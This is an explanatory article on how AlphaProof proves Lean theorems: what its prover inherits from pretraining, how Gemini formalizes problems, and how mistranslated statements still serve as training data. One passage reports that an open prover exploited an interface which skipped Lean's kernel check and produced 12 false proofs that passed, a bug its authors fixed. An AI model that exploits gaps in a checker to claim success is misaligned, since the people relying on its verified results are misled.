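# AlphaProof: what it takes from pretrained language models, and whether its prover needs to represent itself

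## Lean, AlphaZero and what AlphaProof did in 2024

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. The announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), describes AlphaProof as coupling a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

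### Lean, tactics and proof states

Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs in prose with symbols, and other mathematicians judge whether they hold, but a Lean proof is code. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes a small open prover built on AlphaProof's design, explains that every statement in Lean is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function expecting a number receives one.

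Most people build such values a piece at a time with commands called tactics, instead of writing them out by hand. *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook, likens these commands to the instructions in an informal proof, such as unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma, or simplify. After each tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it, and the list of open goals is the proof state.

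A small example is the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", for any two statements p and q. In Lean's notation this is p ∧ q → q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The proof takes five tactics. In the table, ⊢ separates the hypotheses on its left from the statement to prove on its right.

| Tactic | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p |
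| `cases h` | hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q **and** hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p |
| `exact hq` | hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p |
| `exact hp` | none |

The natural first step in proving any implication is the tactic `intro`, which assumes the left-hand side, names it h, and leaves the right-hand side as the goal. Next, `cases` splits h into its two halves, named hp and hq, without changing the goal. Then `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, each with the same hypotheses. The last two tactics each close one of these goals using the hypothesis that states it, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

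If someone had typed `exact hp` for the first of the two goals, Lean would have rejected it at once without human review, because hp is a proof of p and the goal is q. But Lean also accepts some bad tactics. The textbook chapter gives the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which is easy to prove, and a tactic that replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean permits the step, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, has no proof. A person or program searching for proofs in Lean therefore needs some sense of which legal steps are likely to lead to a proof.

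Goals do not always separate as cleanly as they do in the table. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number in between. Lean produces the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m stands for a number not yet chosen. Both goals must use the same number, so they are not independent.

Lean's guarantee holds only if its kernel, the small core program that checks the finished proof, is not bypassed. Kripner and Straka's prover used an interface to Lean that, in an early version, did not run the kernel's check after each tactic, and the prover produced 12 false proofs of contest problems that passed. Lean itself rejects the example they print. They added a check of each new step and now confirm every finished proof in Lean directly.

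Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is written by volunteers and holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs by Kripner and Straka's count. This is very little data by the standards of machine learning, and the shortage shaped AlphaProof. Google DeepMind says the scarcity of human-written formal proofs was the main thing limiting the use of formal languages in machine learning.

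### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage in training most language models. Engineers train a neural network on a large body of text or code, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions of the parts it has not seen, usually the next word. Nobody has to label the text or choose it for a particular task. The network learns vocabulary, notation and a good deal about how the things in the text are related.

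Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller set of examples of the target task. For a theorem prover, these might be pairs from Mathlib, each with a proof state and the tactic a human author used there.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. It doesn't need worked examples, but it does need a reliable way to score results. The rules provide this in board games, and Lean provides it in formal mathematics by checking proofs.

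An early prover went through similar stages in the same order. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) pretrained a network of 774 million parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, then on 72 billion from a more mathematical collection. They fine-tuned it on tactics from Mathlib. They then had it attempt proofs, retrained it on the ones that worked, and repeated the cycle. They call this expert iteration, and it is a simple relative of reinforcement learning. Eight rounds raised the share of held-out Mathlib theorems it proved in a single attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%.

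### How AlphaZero learned board games

AlphaZero skipped the first two stages. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started from a network with random parameters and gave it only the rules, with no human games.

The network takes a board position s and returns a policy and a value, (p, v) = f(s). The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. In chess the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.

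Before choosing a move, AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 800 simulations per search in training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line through a tree of possible continuations. At each position it favors moves that have a high probability under the policy, have led to good values so far, and have seldom been tried in earlier simulations. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and that value feeds into the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the number of visits to each move from the current position gives a new set of probabilities, π, which AlphaZero uses instead of the policy's to pick its move.

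Training then pulls the network toward what the search and the game revealed. With z for the final result, the quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate v was far from the actual result. The second is large when the policy p put low probability on moves that the search favored. The third, in which θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a constant, discourages large parameter values. A better policy and value estimate improve the next search, which then gives the policy a better target to imitate.

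For chess this took 44 million games and nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the games. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) summarize a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its strength lay in choosing which positions to examine.

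### When the board is a theorem

In mathematics, a proof state replaces the board position, a tactic replaces the move, and Lean supplies the rules. But three features of board games are missing.

One is the fixed list of moves, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. To prove that a number with a given property exists, for instance, the prover may have to write that number down, and no list of 4,672 entries will have it. Polu and colleagues call this an infinite action space, and cite earlier work at OpenAI that handles it by letting a language model write the tactic as text. Pretraining therefore has a use here that it did not have in AlphaZero. A chess program with random parameters still plays legal chess, since the rules filter its moves, whereas a language model with random parameters hardly ever produces valid Lean. Kripner and Straka give essentially this reason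 for training their network on text and human proofs before any reinforcement learning, saying that writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself.

Theorem proving also lacks an opponent. A program that plays against itself always faces an adversary of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and if it is too hard, the prover fails, receives no reward and learns almost nothing. Polu and colleagues argue that self-play is useful mainly because it provides an automatic curriculum, and that a large set of statements of varied difficulty can serve the same purpose, even without proofs. Their own sets were partly handmade, and they suggested that machine translation from ordinary mathematical language might one day supply more statements. AlphaProof did this on a very large scale.

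Proving also differs from playing a game because goals can split. A prover needs only one good tactic in each proof state, just as a player needs one good move in each position, but if that tactic leaves two goals, the prover must prove both. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a later prover from the company Harmonic, states the general rule that a state needs any one of its actions to succeed, and an action needs every one of its resulting states to be proved. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes this as a game in which one player chooses tactics and an opponent picks the hardest of the resulting goals.

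AlphaZero's search causes a problem if carried over unchanged, because it averages. A tactic that leaves one simple goal and one impossible goal may look good on average but is worthless, and the HyperTree paper warns about subgoals that look easy but cannot be solved. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof's search marks a split into several goals with a special "AND node", so that "prove A and B" leads to two searches that must both succeed.

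Unlike a chess player, who must commit to each move, a prover can abandon a line and return to any earlier state, so a single search can cover the whole theorem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the oldest and most prestigious contest for school-age mathematicians. It has six problems, worth seven points each, in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In July 2024, DeepMind tested two systems on that year's problems.

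AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory, but neither of the two in combinatorics. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program that joins a language model to a symbolic engine for geometry, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal notation. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the contest's rules. All four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold began at 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

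The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the systems were not tested on interpreting the questions. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. AlphaProof also kept training during those days on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself. The medal comparison is fair as a measure of the solutions, which were complete and correct, but it indicates little about speed.

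Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* reported from the press briefing that Gowers was surprised by the clever ideas the system sometimes found, and thought it would take more research to analyze how it had found them. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, said the problems challenge the best young mathematicians but are not open research questions.

According to Lean's timeline, Aristotle reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 using Lean, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September 2026. The latest is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,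 proved it with the company's model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, after several independent checkers had accepted it.

### The parts of AlphaProof

AlphaProof has four parts, and a problem passes through them in this order:

> problem in English → formalizer → statement in Lean → prover ⇄ Lean → checked proof → training loop → improved prover

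The formalizer is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, that DeepMind fine-tuned to translate problems into Lean. It was given about one million problems, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the *Nature* article, reports that it produced 80 million formal statements. At the Olympiad, people translated the problems instead. The prover is a neural network combined with a tree search. It proposes tactics and tries to prove or disprove the statement. The double arrow stands for its constant exchange with Lean, which runs each tactic and returns the goals that remain. The training loop trains the prover's network on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, after which the prover can handle somewhat harder statements.

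One question is how much of this AlphaProof owes to general pretraining, and in which parts. The announcement says that the formalizer is based on Gemini, but for the prover it mentions only "a pre-trained language model", which may have little in common with Gemini. The other question is whether the prover needs to represent itself. AlphaZero's value v estimates how games will end when AlphaZero plays them, so the correct estimate depends on how well AlphaZero plays. The prover's network also makes estimates about proofs that the prover has yet to find. It may need some representation of the prover to make them, or a representation of the mathematics may be enough.

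## What the prover's network learns before reinforcement learning

AlphaProof could draw on general knowledge in three ways. The prover's network could start with weights that already contain such knowledge from earlier training. Another model could produce the prover's training data. Or another model could help while the prover works on a problem.

Gemini supplies training data and helps with problem solving. The formalizer, a version of Gemini, writes the Lean statements that the prover trains on. At the 2024 Olympiad, Gemini 1.5 Pro also proposed candidate answers to the problems that asked for one, as a reader of the *Nature* article notes in the Lean forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, opened by Wieser (2025). In a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro breaks open problems into smaller goals and passes some of them to AlphaProof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov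 and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that Nexus solved nine open problems from a catalog named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which AlphaProof solved alone.

Practice statements and outside help give the prover little of Gemini's general knowledge. A Lean statement about prime numbers contains almost nothing about the people who study them, or about AI. If the prover's network has learned anything about mathematicians, programmers or language models, it most likely did so from the text DeepMind first trained it on.

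### How the network turns a proof state into a tactic

The prover's network has 3 billion parameters, arranged in an encoder of 18 blocks and a decoder of 24, according to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). It is a transformer, like most language models. Each block first combines information across the tokens in a text, a step called attention, and then processes each token separately.

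The encoder converts each token of the proof state into a vector, a list of numbers that can depend on the whole state. In the state h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p, for example, the vector for h can reflect both that h is a proof of "p and q" and that the goal has the same two statements in the opposite order.

The decoder writes the tactic, one token at a time. At each point it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written to give a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole tactic a in a state s is the product of these:

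π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose the decoder gives `cases` a probability of 0.6 as the first token, then `h` a probability of 0.9. The tactic `cases h` has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, ignoring the end marker. Because the decoder builds tactics from tokens, the network needs a fixed list of tokens but no list of tactics. It samples six tactics for a state, and the encoder saves computation by processing the state only once for all six.

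These probabilities are the policy. The network also has a value output, which spreads probability over 64 bins, whereas AlphaZero's is a single number between −1 and +1. In Kripner and Straka's open prover, which also has 64 bins, each bin stands for a possible depth of the remaining proof, from 1 to 64 tactics along its longest branch. The network's estimate is the average depth, weighted by probability. If it puts 50% on a depth of 3, 30% on 4 and 20% on 10, the estimate is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.7.

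*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives the network 30 billion parameters, ten times the developers' figure of 3 billion, but the other settings fit only the smaller number. The network has 16 attention heads of size 128, which in a standard transformer means vectors of 2,048 numbers. The layers that process each token separately are six times as wide. An encoder block of this shape has about 67 million parameters, and a decoder block has about 84 million because it has an extra attention layer that reads the encoder's output. The network's 18 encoder blocks and 24 decoder blocks therefore have about 3.2 billion parameters in total.

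### Pretraining on mathematics and code

According to the supplement, DeepMind pretrained this network on 300 billion tokens. The supplement doesn't describe the contents of the corpus, but *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, gives a second-hand account. According to the notes, the corpus consisted only of mathematics and code, without large-scale web data, and the model was relatively small. A small network is an advantage because a proof search has to run it on every new proof state.

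According to the notes, pretraining included next-token prediction, the usual task for language models, and span reconstruction, in which the network fills in passages that the developers have removed. For instance, it might have to recover "n = 2k" from "since n is even, we can write ___ for some integer k". In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder would normally process the text with the gap and the decoder would write the missing piece. Both tasks resemble the network's later job of reading a page or so of context and producing a short continuation. In pretraining, the encoder handled up to 1,024 tokens and the decoder up to 256.

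DeepMind trained the network on both tasks to get more out of the text, according to the notes. Pretraining updated the network's weights 3 million times, using 4,096 sequences of text each time, or about 12.3 billion sequences in total. If every sequence filled both the encoder's and the decoder's windows, 1,280 tokens in all, the network processed about 15.7 trillion tokens, equal to about 52 passes over the corpus. Shorter sequences would mean fewer passes.

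Fifty passes is a lot by the standards of large language models, whose developers usually have enough text to go through most of it only once or a few times. The network learns less from each repetition, although span reconstruction helps if the gaps fall in different places on each pass. Repetition also makes memorization easier, since a fact that appeared in only one document could have come up about 50 times.

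The earlier prover by Polu and colleagues was trained first on general web text and then on mathematics. If the notes on Schrittwieser's post are right, AlphaProof's network skipped the web text stage.

### Whether the prover started from Gemini

Some descriptions of AlphaProof treat it as a version of Gemini. VIPS's catalog entry *DeepMind AlphaProof* describes it as a Gemini-based language model fine-tuned to write and verify Lean proofs. The entry also lists a context window of 32,768 tokens, 32 times the encoder size in the developers' pretraining settings. It may confuse the prover with the formalizer.

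Google DeepMind has not described the prover this way. Its 2024 announcement mentions only "a pre-trained language model". Even the phrase "based on Gemini" doesn't necessarily mean that a model started from Gemini's weights. The announcement applies the phrase to AlphaGeometry 2's language model but adds that the team trained that model from scratch, so the model presumably took its design from Gemini.

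The training settings also suggest that the prover is a separate network. Three million steps on its own corpus looks much more like training from scratch than adapting a finished model. If the corpus was limited to mathematics and code, the prover cannot have started from Gemini's weights, because Gemini's training was much broader. This last argument depends on a reader's summary of a blog post, so it is not proof, but nothing in the developers' own documents contradicts it. The prover most likely inherited no weights from Gemini.

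AlphaProof's prover was a pre-trained language model in the sense that it began with knowledge from text that people had written for other purposes. It probably lacked, at the start, the broad knowledge of everyday life, current events and AI assistants that people associate with a chatbot.

### Fine-tuning on Mathlib

After pretraining, the network could presumably continue a mathematical argument or a piece of code, but it had not been specifically taught to respond to a proof state with a tactic. DeepMind taught it to do this by fine-tuning it on 300,000 pairs of proof states and human tactics from Mathlib. The short proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" would yield five such pairs, one for each tactic.

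These pairs take some work to prepare. A Mathlib file contains the tactics but not the proof states in between, which appear only when Lean runs the proof. Mathlib's contributors also often pack several steps into one command. Kripner and Straka made a similar set with software that runs each proof, splits the compound commands into single steps and checks that the result still works. The software left out 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs because it could not verify the converted versions. The remaining 92,927 proofs gave 287,000 steps, or about three per proof.

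For each state, Kripner and Straka also recorded how deep the rest of the human proof was. This let them train the value output before their prover had found any proofs of its own. At that stage the output estimates how much is left of a human proof from Mathlib, which may be longer or shorter than the prover's own would be.

Mathlib fine-tuning used far less data than pretraining. Even if every pair had filled a 1,024-token encoder and the 64-token decoder used at this stage, the pairs would total about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning lasted 500 steps, again with 4,096 samples each, for a total of about 2 million samples, or about seven passes over the pairs.

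*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the purpose of this stage as learning to imitate the common steps of human provers. To do this, the network must predict what a Mathlib author would do next. It can do so by learning which tactics regularly go with which goals, without representing the author as a person or representing that an author exists.

### How the stages compare in size

The network continues to train on Mathlib after fine-tuning, during the main reinforcement learning run. Hubert and colleagues list a million steps for this run. Mathlib pairs make up 10% of its training samples, and the other 90% come from the prover's own work. The table gives the resulting totals, assuming the 10% applies to every batch.

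| Training data | Steps | Samples processed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus, 300 billion tokens | 3,000,000 | 12.3 billion | up to 52 |
| Mathlib pairs in fine-tuning, 300,000 | 500 | 2 million | 7 |
| Mathlib pairs in reinforcement learning, 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 410 million | 1,365 |
| The prover's own state-tactic pairs | the same 1,000,000 | 3.7 billion | varies, as new pairs replace old ones |

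Reinforcement learning therefore processed about 2,000 times as many samples as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning was enough to get the prover started, but almost all of its training in choosing tactics came later. This includes its training on human tactics, since each Mathlib pair appeared about 200 times as often in reinforcement learning as in fine-tuning. Kripner and Straka use the same 10% share in their prover and say that it makes training more stable.

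Pretraining was nevertheless the largest stage by this measure, with three times as many sequences as reinforcement learning. The measure counts only the examples used to adjust the weights, not the searches that produced the prover's own proofs, and it treats a page of a textbook and a three-word tactic as one example each. Even so, it shows that pretraining was more than a brief preliminary.

### What the corpus could teach about people and AI

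Mathematical writing and code can reveal something about the people who write them. Training datasets for mathematical language models often include scientific papers and web pages as well as programs. Mathematicians name theorems after each other, call some steps obvious and others surprising, and note which questions earlier attempts failed to settle. A network trained on enough of this writing could learn something about what mathematicians know, want to prove and find hard.

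Programmers leave even more traces of themselves. In comments, they explain why a piece of code exists, warn the next person not to change it, or apologize for a shortcut. In documentation, they describe what users are likely to get wrong. Some code is about AI, such as programs that train neural networks, play games by tree search, or query a language model. If the corpus included a good sample of public code from the early 2020s, it very likely included some of this. It may also have included papers on automated theorem proving and descriptions of AlphaZero.

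So the network could have learned that AI systems exist, how people train them and what a prover is. It would not have learned from this that it was such a system, because the text describes many programs and neither next-token prediction nor span reconstruction identifies any of them as the network being trained. The text also could not have described the finished AlphaProof, which DeepMind had not yet trained.

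All of this concerns what the network could have learned. The evidence for what it did learn is much narrower, and it comes mainly from six proofs printed in the supplement. The shortest solves a problem from the 2020 Olympiad about four real numbers, with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof needed two tactics. The first brings in a theorem from Mathlib named `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted`, a form of the rule that a geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. AlphaProof used a, b, c and d both as the numbers to be averaged and as their weights, which gives

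aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

The second tactic calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure in Lean for proving inequalities, and gives it hints that include the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. The procedure then completes the proof.

The name of the Mathlib theorem doesn't appear in the problem. The network produced it from the proof state alone, so the name, and some sense of when the theorem is useful, must have been in its weights. This is good evidence that the finished prover knows a fair amount of Mathlib, but it doesn't show when the prover learned it. The name could have come from code in the pretraining corpus, from fine-tuning, or from the hundreds of millions of Mathlib samples mixed into reinforcement learning.

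Other proofs in the supplement look much less human. AlphaProof names variables `and` and `and'`, and in one place puts three pairs of parentheses around a single word. A Mathlib reviewer would reject this style, although Lean accepts it, so by then the prover had clearly moved some way from imitating Mathlib's authors. One proof, for a problem from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, uses λ and $ in a way that was standard in the previous version of Lean but that Mathlib now discourages. This might come from older Lean code in the pretraining data, although the prover could also have learned it later.

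There is no comparable evidence of what the network learned about people or AI systems. Researchers can ask a chatbot what it knows about language models, but the prover produces only tactics, and a working tactic doesn't show whether the network has a concept of a programmer. To find out, they would need a different kind of experiment, such as testing whether the network's internal activity distinguishes text about AI systems from other text.

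Such knowledge may also have faded. The training data listed for the stages after pretraining consist of proof states and tactics, with no essays, papers or ordinary programs. Over more than 4 billion samples, training did not directly favor keeping anything that did not help the network predict a tactic or estimate how a proof would go.

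## What the general language model supplies: statements, answers and variants

After fine-tuning, the prover's network still needed theorems to practice on. Gemini supplied them by translating problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalization. Gemini also proposed answers to problems that ask for one, and a language model, most likely Gemini, wrote variants of problems that the prover could not yet solve.

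### From a sentence to a Lean statement

Consider the exercise "Prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even." One translation into Lean is:

`theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by sorry`

The translator first has to decide what kind of number the exercise is about, here the integers, written ℤ. The English leaves this out because only whole numbers are odd or even, but Lean requires it. The two conditions follow, that a is odd and that b is odd, each with a name that a proof can use. The claim that a + b is even comes next. The word `sorry` stands in for the proof, which the prover has to supply.

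Lean can check that such a statement is well formed. It would reject a missing bracket, an undefined word, or a claim that a triangle is even. But Lean does not process the English exercise, so it cannot check that the statement means the same thing, and a translator can write a valid Lean statement of the wrong problem.

A few years ago, language models were only moderately good at translating problems into Lean. *FIMO* (2023), a collection of Olympiad-level problems in Lean, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 translated 149 of 245 problems from the Olympiad's shortlists when it received feedback on its attempts, including 60 of the 121 in number theory. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), tools that give the translator feedback have since made invalid statements a smaller problem. The harder errors that remain are in meaning,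 such as a statement that departs from the original or requires too much.

DeepMind tested the formalizer's translations on 100 competition problems, 50 from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 50 from the Putnam competition, all from even-numbered years between 1962 and 2022. Hubert and colleagues list the problems by name. Contest problems suit this test because they are carefully worded and because people have translated many of them by hand, so an evaluator can compare the machine's version with a human one.

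### Why one problem gives many statements

The formalizer produced 80 million statements from one million problems, or about 80 per problem. A single problem can have many reasonable translations. Some differ only in form, such as writing a ≥ b instead of b ≤ a, or listing the conditions in a different order. A language model's output is also partly random, so running the formalizer several times on the same problem can produce several versions. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a student presentation by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, describes the 80 million statements as syntactic and logical variations of the original million.

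Other versions differ in content. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, begun at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements drawn largely from research mathematics. One source problem typically leads to several statements, including special cases and generalizations. For example, a well-known conjecture says that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Contributors can state separate theorems for the whole conjecture, the known cases up to size 664, and the first open case, size 668. They are also encouraged to add alternative translations where the wording of a problem is ambiguous.

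The 80 million statements therefore contain far fewer than 80 million mathematical ideas. The repetition still has some value for training, since a prover that has seen a problem in several forms should depend less on any one of them. If one translation of a problem is faulty, the prover can also still learn from any that are correct.

### How a wrong translation can still train the prover

Suppose a textbook says that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n, and the formalizer translates this word for word:

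`∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The Lean statement is false because it fails when n is 0. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 0 − 1 to be 0. The left-hand side is then 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, but the right-hand side is 0. The formalizer could have avoided this by adding the condition that n is at least 1, or by using the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1.

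The prover can disprove the faulty version by proving its negation, written with ¬. As before, ⊢ comes before the goal.

| Tactic | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n |
| `intro h` | h : ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n ⊢ False |
| `have h0 := h 0` | h : (as above), h0 : 0 - 1 + 1 = 0 ⊢ False |
| `simp at h0` | none |

The first tactic assumes the statement, so the goal becomes to derive a contradiction. The second applies the statement to the number 0. The third simplifies the result to 1 = 0, the required contradiction.

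Lean accepts this like any other proof, and the prover can learn from it to check 0 whenever a goal subtracts natural numbers. That also helps with correct translations, since Lean's subtraction works the same way in all of them. Disproofs were a regular part of training. Hubert and colleagues give a "disprove rate" of 50% for the main run, which presumably means that half of the attempts were to prove the negation.

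A faulty translation does less damage here than a faulty example does in ordinary machine learning. A network trained on a photograph of a cat labeled as a dog learns something false. A faulty translation changes the question, but Lean still checks the answer to the new question correctly. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead AlphaProof's development, made a similar point in Jacek Krywko's article *DeepMind’s latest*, saying, "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations."

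Some translation errors make a statement useless for practice. If a translation assumes that n is a natural number smaller than 0, the assumption can never hold, and any conclusion follows from it. The prover can then finish in a step or two and learns almost nothing about the intended problem. Other errors produce statements that are too hard to prove or disprove, which wastes search time. Neither kind of error teaches the prover false mathematics, and with 80 million statements DeepMind could tolerate some useless ones.

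An audit in *Formal Conjectures* gives an idea of which kinds of error are most common, although humans review every contribution to that collection, which was not the case for AlphaProof's training set. Of 100 statements, at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these had slightly different meanings but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Most of the 14 could still serve as practice, including any of the four that the prover could disprove. But proving any of the 14 would not by itself show that the original claim was true.

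### When the original question matters

Erdős problem 125, which the agent in AlphaProof Nexus solved, shows how much one word can matter. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, so that A begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Let B be the same for base 4, beginning 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21. The problem is whether the set of all sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, has positive density.

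Mathematicians use "density" in more than one sense. The natural density of a set S is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to S. It exists only if this share settles down. The lower density always exists, and is

lim inf |S ∩ {1, …, N}| / N

A set's lower density is, roughly, the lowest level to which its share of the numbers up to N keeps returning as N grows. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999 or 9,999, but about five ninths of those up to 1,999 or 19,999. Their share keeps fluctuating, so the set has no natural density, but its lower density is 1/9. Whether the set has positive density therefore depends on which definition is used.

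Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent first found a proof about natural density. The proof was valid, but it prompted a correction to the problem that changed "density" to "lower density". The agent then proved that the lower density is zero, which settled a question from 1996. The second result is stronger. It rules out a positive natural density, but ruling that out doesn't make the lower density zero. The numbers beginning with 1, for example, have no natural density but have a positive lower density.

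The formalizer is not always at fault in such cases. The agent also solved the 57th problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for functions whose values are real numbers, and Green then explained that he had meant complex numbers. *Formal Conjectures* counts 291 errors that contributors have found and fixed, and 39 of them came from the sources, which had left something unsaid or contained a mistake. The other 252 arose in translation:

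| Origin of the error | Number fixed |
|---|---|
| Misstated part of the problem, such as a missing condition | 140 |
| Overlooked how Lean defines something, such as subtraction | 103 |
| Source left a convention unsaid | 23 |
| Source had changed through repetition, usually a typo | 15 |
| Misread Lean's notation, such as brackets | 9 |
| Source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

One of the 103 concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But a polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. The corrected version applies the requirement only up to the polynomial's highest power.

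The prover can help find such errors. AlphaProof tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find faulty translations. It also runs on new submissions before reviewers accept them. It found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918, which is about coloring infinite graphs. The draft required a certain number of colors to equal the smallest infinity, whereas the wording in a 1968 paper was "at most". An easy disproof of a bad translation, which teaches the prover a little during training, here warns people who want the problem solved that the statement may be wrong.

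Test lemmas can catch some errors before anyone attempts the main problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. For instance, the sequence that counts the divisors of n begins 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4. If the translation omitted n itself as a divisor, the sequence would begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, and the first test would fail.

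These tests check only the definition of the sequence, so the definition can pass them all even if the conjecture is mistranslated. For example, the catalog might say that every term after the tenth is even, while the Lean version says that every term is even. People therefore also reviewed the proofs by hand, and found 44 that were the first proofs of correctly translated conjectures.

### Candidate answers

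Four of the six Olympiad problems in 2024 asked contestants to find something before proving it. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A proof in Lean needs a complete statement, so someone or something has to supply the answer.

Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* that the Lean version of this problem left the answer blank, in the form "the set of all α with this property = ?". According to a passage from the *Nature* article that a reader quotes in Wieser's later thread, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers for the four problems of this kind. Gemini could run Python programs, and its instructions included examples written by people.

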